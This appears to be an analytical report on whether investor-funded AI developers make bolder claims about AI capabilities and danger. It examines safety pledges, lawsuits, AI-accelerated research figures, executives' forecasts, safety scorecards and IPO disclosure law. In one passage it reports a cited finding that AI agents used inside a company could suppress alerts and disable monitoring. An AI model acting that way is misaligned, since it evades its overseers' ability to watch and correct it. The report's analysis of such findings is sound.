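Anthropic's lost sales are harder to estimate and may have been much larger, but they were temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organizations in June. By October, security professionals who met its requirements could apply to use a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Briefly delaying sales of a model that every large company has heard of is a weaker signal than permanently deciding not to sell it. The delay is still a stronger signal than a warning alone, especially since OpenAI or Google might have released something similar in the meantime.

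Plaintiffs can also cite a company's warnings against it in court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that their case relies partly on the companies' own acknowledgments that the technology could someday destroy humanity. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous".

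To support this, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites safety findings that OpenAI itself published. One was that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem and that OpenAI has been open about its efforts to address it. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

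If the plaintiffs succeed, developers will have a strong financial reason to say less about danger. But keeping quiet wouldn't necessarily have protected them. Meta and Anthropic talk about AI risk very differently, yet both are defendants in the nonprofits' case. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public with its *promises* about safety, so reassuring people can be as risky as alarming them. Most of the warnings came years before these lawsuits, and the people who gave them may not have expected to be sued. If they didn't, the lawsuits are weak evidence of whether they were sincere.

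### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what it would do as its models became more dangerous. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That promise could have cost Anthropic far more than delaying a product.

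Keeping this promise to pause would have been expensive for a company that depended on investors' money. Google could stop developing AI for a year and still earn a lot of money from advertising, but Anthropic would have had to ask investors to support a company that had stopped working on its next product. A promise to pause should therefore be more convincing from a developer that depends on investors than from an established company with other income, as long as people expect the developer to keep it.

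In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a new policy. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes between what the company will do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its more ambitious safety plans became "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and it will publicly grade itself on them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

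Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act once a model crossed a danger threshold, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the planned safeguards might have been impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

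Anthropic's old policy did place some burdens on the company. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to develop them. The new policy adds a requirement to publish risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review them. But a pause would be a greater burden than any of these measures.

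Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had gone back on its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any laboratory worthless. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. A sincere company might give up a promise once it saw that its rivals wouldn't stop, though a cynical one would give the same explanation. But if a company can withdraw a promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice, the promise isn't strong evidence of commitment, and outsiders will reasonably discount the next one.

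In November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic had announced the February change to its pledges in a public post, so "quietly" seems an unfair description of that change. More than 1,000 people signed the statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which led the campaign.

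Many of the signatories are among the people most worried about AI, such as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They complain that Anthropic warns of a real danger, races toward it anyway, and profits from seeming responsible. Bender makes nearly the opposite objection, that the claims of power are unsubstantiated, but both sides call the company's message marketing.

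It also points to a different reason investors might respond to warnings. They may like a developer that seems careful because it looks less likely to cause a disaster or a scandal, even if they don't care how powerful its models are. A company that attracts investors by seeming careful would want to keep its safety promises, or at least be seen to keep them, while one that attracts them with powerful models would have less reason to make any. Anthropic's share sale went ahead the day after the statement appeared, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had probably decided to buy before they read the statement, so the sale doesn't show how much they valued Anthropic's reputation for safety.

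## Do companies that need funding make bolder claims about capabilities?

A fair comparison needs several developers talking about the same thing at about the same time. That happened in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published figures on how much AI was helping them build better AI. Progress could become very fast if AI systems can help create more capable successors, which then help create even better ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The first company to achieve it might pull far ahead, so investors have good reason to care about such claims.

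Some investors were funding startups that aimed to build AI that improves itself. Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for this, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Another startup, Discovery Loop, planned to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI. Two venture capital firms led its funding, and Google supplied money and computing power.

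### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in a June 4 post that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production software, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also said its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. In the post, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that AI might soon design and train its successors without people, so that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

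These figures measure the amount of code, not research progress. If the total was eight times what engineers wrote in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the engineers still wrote 1.6 times as much as they did in 2024. They would be writing less than in 2024 only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. AI may also write longer programs than a person would for the same job.

The post said "We are not there yet" and proposed a way for the whole industry to pause. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* called the warning politically fraught because Anthropic was a front-runner in the race it wanted to slow.

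OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, mostly measured how much the company's researchers used agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. It reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot over that period.

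OpenAI's boldest claim in the report was that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the report also showed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its usage figures might suggest. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist published a post the same day calling for AI companies to slow down.

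OpenAI also tried to measure results by having an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long each task would take a person. This comes closer to measuring research progress than counting code or hours of agent work, but it leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers were also asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

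In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came to a much more modest conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI research and development as a whole had not sped up significantly. Some parts were being automated, but people remained involved.

### Similar figures, different conclusions

Google's figures were similar to Anthropic's. AI was writing more than 75% of the production code at Google's lab, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Between April and September, the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% to 91%. It would be hard to tell from the code figures alone which company had warned that AI might soon build its own successors.

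Google also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. OpenAI's people stepped in on just over half of the longer successful tasks that researchers had handed to agents. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show whether OpenAI's AI needed less help. OpenAI's tasks may not have involved any code, and the code changes Google counted may have taken only a few minutes each.

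The kind of document also matters. Google's finding comes from a safety report, in a chapter on the risks of automated AI research. Rapid acceleration would have been a danger sign there, and Google might have had to explain why its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI were writing for the public about where AI was heading. The same company would probably sound bolder in a public essay than in a risk assessment.

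Independent evidence fits Google's caution, without showing that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerated. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) provisionally answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. But neither company had claimed that AI could already do the whole job. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, on which the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models that couldn't reason at length before answering had gained only 6 points a year. Steady progress doesn't suggest that AI is accelerating its own development, though AI's help could be making up for research that is getting harder.

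### Google grows bolder

The contrast between Google and its rivals became less clear in late November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running Google DeepMind from its cofounder Demis Hassabis in August (Nolan, 2026), told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to the lab's recent jump in capabilities and faster releases, according to Acento's Spanish version of the interview, *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* (2026). In October, Google had credited its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

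Both accounts could be true. AI may have sped up some of the steps without greatly speeding up the whole process, and Google released more models after the October report. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, as a grander name for much the same partial automation that Google had reported in October. The News International's description of the approach, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, is close to that.

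Google's competitive position had changed a lot in the meantime. In August, its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule and several top researchers had left, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Between October 13 and November 18, it launched four Gemini 4 models, which put it back among the leaders. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu denied that Google had given up on beating the startups. This suggests that much of the difference in how boldly developers talk comes simply from whether they have something to show.

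Even Alphabet may have had a funding-related reason to impress investors that autumn, because it planned to sell shares gradually starting in the third quarter.

### When will human-level AI arrive?

Heads of AI companies have often predicted when AI will match or surpass people. These are some of their best-known forecasts:

| Speaker | When and where | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Interview on X, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years |
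| Elon Musk, xAI | World Economic Forum in Davos, January 2026 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Essay on Amodei's website, October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields as early as 2026, or possibly much later |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Essay on Altman's website, September 2024 | Superintelligence possibly in "a few thousand days" |
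| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Company livestream, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Press briefing in London, March 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Open letter, July 2025 | Superintelligence "now in sight", with no date |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | *Financial Times* interview, February 2026 | Human-level performance at most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months |

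Musk and Amodei gave some of the earliest dates, and both ran companies that depended on investors. Hassabis, whose lab was funded by Google's profits, gave one of the latest. This roughly fits the theory that companies exaggerate when they need funding. But Suleyman works for one of the most profitable companies in the world, and his forecast for office work is among the boldest in the table.

The timeline in Altman's essay is closer to Hassabis's forecast than it sounds. Two thousand days from September 2024 is early 2030 and three thousand is late 2032, both within Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035. But Altman was predicting something harder, since superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

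Developers that are raising money also don't seem to be the vaguest. If investors punish only promises that come due, a company that needs their money has reason to avoid dates it might miss. Yet OpenAI named a month for its automated researcher, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), while Zuckerberg gave no date. Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google wrote only that human-level AI "could be here within the coming years" in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). Hassabis told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training, which is a research direction rather than a promise.

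Views can vary about as much within a company as between companies. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, cofounder Sergey Brin, appearing with Hassabis, expected human-level AI before 2030, while Hassabis expected it soon after. At Microsoft, a year before Suleyman's forecast, chief executive Satya Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was nonsensical for companies to declare that they had reached AGI.

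### Which forecasts held up?

A bold claim that comes true is useful disclosure, even if it also helps a company sell shares. Revenue growth is one rough check on whether such claims are true. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI three- to fourfold. A company growing that fast can make bold claims about its current products without exaggerating much.

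Revenue measures only what customers will pay for today's models, so it is weak evidence for or against the largest promises, such as superintelligence in the 2030s.

Some forecasts clearly failed. Musk's 2025 date for an AI smarter than the smartest person passed without one. In September 2026, OpenAI still reported that agents needed "significant human steering" to succeed at research tasks. By then Musk had repeated the forecast with a later date, and missing the first one apparently hadn't kept investors away.

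Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Eight months after that deadline, the published figure was "more than 80%" even at Anthropic. Claude had been writing only a few percent of the company's code the month before Amodei spoke. His forecast was too early, but a forecast that the share would stay low would have been much further off.

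Other forecasts are hard to score. Amodei's "as early as 2026, or possibly much later" can hardly be proved wrong. OpenAI met its research intern goal by its own measurements, under a definition loose enough to include a system that needs supervision. A deadline is a real test only if the company says in advance what would count as missing it.

### What can six companies show?

Even if the three of these six companies that had relied on investors (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) made the three boldest forecasts, that would be only moderately strong evidence that funding matters, and one exception would weaken it a lot. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so those three would take the top three places one time in 20 even if funding made no difference. If Microsoft came third and one of the three fell to fourth, a result at least that favorable to the funding explanation would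 come up by chance two times in 20. If Microsoft came second, it would be four times in 20.

This calculation treats the six companies as independent, but their leaders know each other well. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI, and Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic. Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg. They may have picked up their views of AI from one another long before their current companies had to decide how to fund their work.

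The choice of quotations can also skew the comparison. Altman and Musk speak in public so often that anyone looking for an extreme statement from them will find one. A proper study would collect every dated forecast from each company over a fixed period and have people rate how bold each one was without being told who made it.

Following one person through a change of funding avoids some of these problems. At the end of 2011, when DeepMind still depended on venture capital, Legg made a bold forecast on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028. In 2023, nine years after Google bought DeepMind and it stopped needing investors, he still gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

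## Do companies that need funding say more about danger?

Researchers have scored AI developers on what they publish about risk, but nobody seems to have compared the scores by how the companies are funded. This wouldn't be hard, since most of the scores are public, but they are a poor measure of how much a company warns about danger. Most of the points are for test results, safety policies and promises. A company can publish all of these without any of its leaders warning of danger, and a chief executive can warn of human extinction while the company publishes very little.

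### What the scorecards count

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit. The average score was 53%.

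All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and the researchers say market forces clearly encourage such reporting. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the startup Cohere lowest, at 8%. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The scores cover only what the frameworks say, and companies don't always follow their frameworks. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test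 results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually report them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies. Many of the questions have little to do with danger, such as how much energy it took to train a model. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed the questions. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

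The newest scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence it had collected up to June 3, 2026. The grades run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+) and cover topics from safety tests to military contracts. The experts also saw whether each company had endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence and whether it had filled in the institute's questionnaire, so the scores may partly reflect how well a company gets on with the institute.

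### Sorting the scores by funding

The fundraising developers in this table were relying on investors' money when the researchers scored them:

| Scorecard | Type of company | Scores | Average | Average without one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (%) | Fundraising developers | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Cohere 43, Inflection 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 53 | 47 without Anthropic |
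| White House commitments (%) | Cash-generating incumbents | Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 37, Apple 13 | 54 | 51 without Google |
| Safety frameworks (%) | Fundraising developers | Anthropic 34, OpenAI 33, xAI 16, Magic 11, Cohere 8 | 20 | 17 without Anthropic |
| Safety frameworks (%) | Cash-generating incumbents | Meta 21, Google 20, Amazon 18, Microsoft 18, Nvidia 16, Naver 10 | 17 | 17 without Google |
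| AI Safety Index (0 to 4.3) | Fundraising developers | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, Mistral 0.33 | 1.36 | 1.04 without Anthropic |
| AI Safety Index (0 to 4.3) | Cash-generating incumbents | Google 2.01, Meta 1.32, Alibaba 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.10 without Google |

Wang and colleagues list Adobe's score as 36.7%, but their averages are correct only if it scored 50%, so the table uses 50%. DeepSeek scored 0.47 on the AI Safety Index but is not in the table, because its founder was still funding it entirely when the institute collected its evidence. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to its government, scored 24% for its safety framework and doesn't fit either group.

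On average, the two types of company hardly differ, and a single company can change which type scores higher. Fundraising developers have slightly better safety frameworks, but only because of Anthropic. They average 0.04 points lower on the AI Safety Index, but excluding Mistral would raise their average to 1.62 and put them ahead. Anthropic and Mistral differ by 2.33 points on that index, far more than the two types do.

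The overall index grade covers many things besides disclosure. The experts also gave a separate grade for sharing information, which comes closer to measuring what companies say. When those grades are converted to points, the fundraising developers average 1.74 and the incumbents 1.67. Without Anthropic, the fundraising developers' average falls to 1.35.

The transparency scores don't follow funding either. IBM, an old and profitable company, came first, but the startups Writer and AI21 Labs took the next two places. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36 points, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

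Anthropic and OpenAI do stand out among the largest developers. They averaged 82% on the White House commitments, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta averaged 71%. They were also the only two of the 16 companies that had tested for all the dangers named in the commitments, and the only two with agreements to share information with the US government's AI safety institute. Their safety frameworks scored well above those of the four incumbents.

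This is the best evidence in the scorecards that developers that need funding disclose more, but it comes from only two companies, which may not be independent examples because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Even if funding made no difference, those two companies would take the top two of six places by chance one time in 15.

Smaller startups don't share the pattern. The six largest developers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced AI. They averaged 74% on the White House commitments, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Whether a company is a leading developer predicts its score much better than its funding source does. Leading developers have more dangerous abilities to report and get more attention from regulators and journalists.

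The safety framework scores also leave out companies that never published a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six that promised one in Seoul but hadn't published it. Five were startups: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Giving each of these startups a zero would cut the fundraising developers' average from 20% to 10%, well below the incumbents' 17%. Alibaba had neither published a framework nor promised one.

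Both types of company have also backed away from earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended on investors, and Google DeepMind and Meta, which had profitable businesses behind them, had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

### What the largest companies admit

Most large companies say little about the worst things AI might do. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 somewhat smaller ones for any statement that recognized at least one of 24 AI risks, even if the company didn't say what it was doing about them. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that the figure is 62% for the largest 1,000.

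The companies mostly acknowledged familiar problems. Five risks made up more than half of the acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and harm to human creativity. Almost no company mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, careless racing between developers, or the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, though 272 experts on AI risk had ranked all three as some of the most severe risks.

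Even among companies that make general-purpose AI, far more acknowledged the risk of discrimination (85%) than of misalignment (15%), where an AI pursues goals that people don't want. Employers and banks have faced discrimination lawsuits for decades, so their lawyers know how to write about the subject, but hardly any company has experience describing an AI that resists its makers.

These figures can't show whether developers that are raising funds say more about danger, because the sample includes only companies that were already listed in December 2025. It leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The figures do show what an ordinary large company says, which is very different from what Anthropic says publicly. They also come from company documents, so they probably miss warnings that executives gave only in interviews.

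### Test results without warnings, and warnings without test results

The Future of Life Institute collected leaders' public statements about catastrophe separately from test reports and safety frameworks. It didn't publish a separate score for those statements, so anyone comparing companies' warnings has to rely on the institute's descriptions of them.

Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Nobody in the leadership of the other eight companies signed. But Z.ai still hasn't published a safety framework, and the company's own communications don't discuss extreme risks.

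Meta's leaders long said little about catastrophe, or argued against worrying about it. But when Stelling and colleagues checked how well the 12 frameworks described the steps by which AI could cause a disaster, Meta's ranked first.

Counting words can also blur the distinction between advertising and warning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, while "risk" rose from 45 to 386. Some of the increase may be because OpenAI was publishing more. A count like this also doesn't distinguish an advertisement such as "our safest model yet" from a warning such as "this model could help someone build a weapon".

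Sam Altman's warnings became milder as the word "safe" appeared on more of OpenAI's website. In early 2023 he said the worst case would be "lights out for all of us". In a 2025 essay he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI was raising more money than ever in those years. If needing investors makes a company warn more, Altman's warnings should have become stronger, unless investors by then no longer needed to be persuaded that the technology was powerful.

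### The companies that don't fit

Mistral has always relied on investors, yet its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, disputes warnings about AI danger. In February 2026 he told *Le Monde* that they were often "distraction tactics". He thinks some large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that keep out smaller competitors. In 2024 he called the pursuit of human-level AI a "pseudo-religious endeavor".

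Whether or not Mensch is right, a company in Mistral's position has a reason to say this. If investors hear "our model is dangerous" as "our model is the best", warnings mainly help the leaders. A company that is behind gains more by persuading people that the warnings are nonsense. So funding may push leaders to emphasize danger and followers to play it down, and an average across all fundraising developers would hide this.

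xAI is a less clear exception, because Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In 2014 he called it humanity's "biggest existential threat". At a Saudi summit in 2024, he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. In 2026 he told jurors that AI "could kill us all", though this was in his lawsuit against Altman, where he may have had legal reasons to stress the danger.

xAI publishes almost no warnings about AI danger, though Musk gives many in interviews. A study of the company's warnings would therefore get very different results depending on whether it counted his interviews or only official documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI doesn't share information about extreme risks, and there was no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI disclosed nothing about its models' risks or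 what it does to reduce them.

Google DeepMind is an exception in the other direction, because two of its cofounders kept warning about AI long after they stopped needing investors. In 2011, when venture capital still funded DeepMind, Shane Legg told an interviewer on the online forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. In 2023, when Google funded the company, he and Demis Hassabis both signed that year's statement on extinction risk from AI. Hassabis has since said it isn't clear how controllable superintelligence will be.

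Legg and Hassabis kept talking about danger for a decade without needing to impress investors. They may have formed the habit while they were raising money, and Google may have found it awkward to stop them, but that doesn't explain why they continued for so long.

At a summit in Paris in 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The same profits fund Google and Google DeepMind, but according to the institute, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and Google's leaders don't.

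### Where Meta and DeepSeek stand now

Meta has said more about catastrophe since it changed its AI leadership in 2025. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings about extinction, left that November. Alexandr Wang, who now runs its main AI laboratory, had warned before he joined that superintelligence could help people engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. Meta's safety framework also now covers more dangers, and the company rose from sixth to fourth place on the AI Safety Index between the winter and summer editions.

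The change is modest so far. After joining Meta, Wang described responsibility partly as a way to win customers, saying people wouldn't otherwise trust the company with a personal AI. Meta's transparency score fell by about half between 2024 and 2025, and the company declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

DeepSeek says very little, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. At a conference in November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli was unusually gloomy about AI's effects on society. He predicted that AI would eventually free people from all work and that this would profoundly disrupt society. He was warning of unemployment and upheaval rather than extinction. DeepSeek has neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework.

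These descriptions of DeepSeek come from before its first outside funding round, so they can't show whether courting investors has changed what it says about danger. Even a later comparison would be hard to interpret. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. If that instruction still applies, DeepSeek's silence may be poor evidence of how investors affect what it says.

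### What else could explain the differences?

The beliefs of the people in charge explain most of the exceptions. Legg and Hassabis kept warning about AI after their funding changed. Meta began to warn more when its leaders changed, although most of its money still came from advertising. Musk called AI a threat years before he founded xAI. Hassabis and Pichai talk about AI quite differently, although they work for the same company.

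However, we mostly know what executives believe from what they say, so using those beliefs to explain their statements is circular. The most useful evidence is what they said before they had much to gain from it, such as Altman's 2015 blog post. The switch from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind offers another test, because the main source of money stayed the same. If the lab now warns less often, that would be further evidence that the person matters more than the funding.

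Employees may also affect how much a company says about danger. Six Anthropic employees, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute found no signatories at Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The numbers are tiny, but the three companies with signatories are also the ones whose leaders have most often warned in public. A chief executive who warns about AI will attract worried researchers, who may then press the company to say more. Funding doesn't seem to be what attracts them, since Google DeepMind has about as many signatories as each of the two developers that depend on investors.

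Pressure to protect an older business could explain why Pichai sounds calmer than Hassabis. Pichai has to answer for Google Search and its advertisers, while Hassabis was running a research lab. The same pressure could explain why so few of the companies that Saeri and colleagues studied mentioned the most severe risks. But it can't be very strong, since Google for years let the heads of its own lab compare AI to nuclear war.

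A company's customers seem to affect how much it documents. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses, including IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. A bank that buys an AI model has to satisfy its own auditors, so it will ask how the supplier trained and tested the model, but it is less likely to ask whether AI could end humanity. The type of customer may therefore explain why a company publishes test results and technical details, but not why it warns about danger.

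A company's country also matters, which makes it harder to compare companies by funding. The three Chinese companies on the AI Safety Index all scored below 1. Chinese rules require AI services to report certain incidents to the authorities, and companies there have less of a tradition of publishing their own safety policies. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last even though Europe has strict AI laws. Among American-owned companies, the fundraising developers average 1.86 and the incumbents 1.67. That gap is wider than the one in the table, but it comes from five companies, and removing Anthropic would reverse it.

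A founder who controls a company can say more or less what he likes about its dangers. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have both had that kind of control. Musk warned of extinction, while Zuckerberg in 2024 described the risk of AI deceiving people as "longer-term" and "theoretical." So a founder's control may make a company's message more personal, but we can't tell from it whether the message will be alarming.

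OpenAI and Anthropic have similar funding but have behaved differently in politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports political candidates who favor AI safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped found a rival group that has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety tests before release. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups itself, and both companies have endorsed an AI safety bill in Illinois. Still, if relying on investors pushed every company toward the same message about danger, it would be surprising for Anthropic and OpenAI's president to back opposing groups.

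Funding could still have an effect that these comparisons are too crude to detect. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and there are at least six other possible explanations for their scores, so any pattern will fit several of them. Company documents may also become less informative, because California now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, however they are funded. As more of what companies publish becomes compulsory, interviews, essays and speeches will be better evidence of what their leaders choose to say.

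## What do companies tell investors about AI risk when they sell shares?

Three AI developers sold shares to the public between June and November 2026: Alphabet, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Anthropic. Each had to describe itself to potential buyers, with lawyers checking the wording. A chief executive who speculates on a podcast about the end of the world risks little more than embarrassment, but a misleading prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars.

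### What the law punishes

In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care, but the company can't.

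Buyers can claim up to the difference between the offering price and what the shares are later worth. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious security failure, and its shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $73 when the failure became public. Investors bought about 1.13 billion shares in the offering, so they could claim up to about $11 billion. Anthropic could reduce this amount by showing that part of the fall had another cause.

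Forecasts are especially risky in a first listing. Since 1995, a federal law has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts if they add suitable warnings, but the law doesn't cover first listings. Alphabet had this protection when it sold shares in 2026, while Anthropic and SpaceX didn't.

The law also gives companies a reason to warn about as many risks as they can. Courts often dismiss a lawsuit over an optimistic statement if the company put a clear and specific warning beside it, and such a warning can also help when a company first lists its shares. Shareholders don't sue when a risk the company warned about never happens. The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires a short summary when the list of risks runs past 15 pages, but long lists remain normal. Satter, Wang and Dastin pointed out in their report on SpaceX's filing that a company doesn't necessarily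 expect the outcomes it lists.

A developer that tells investors its product will transform the economy has a legal reason to add that the product could go badly wrong. A prospectus might therefore contain both bold capability claims and warnings of danger, even if the warnings attract no investors.

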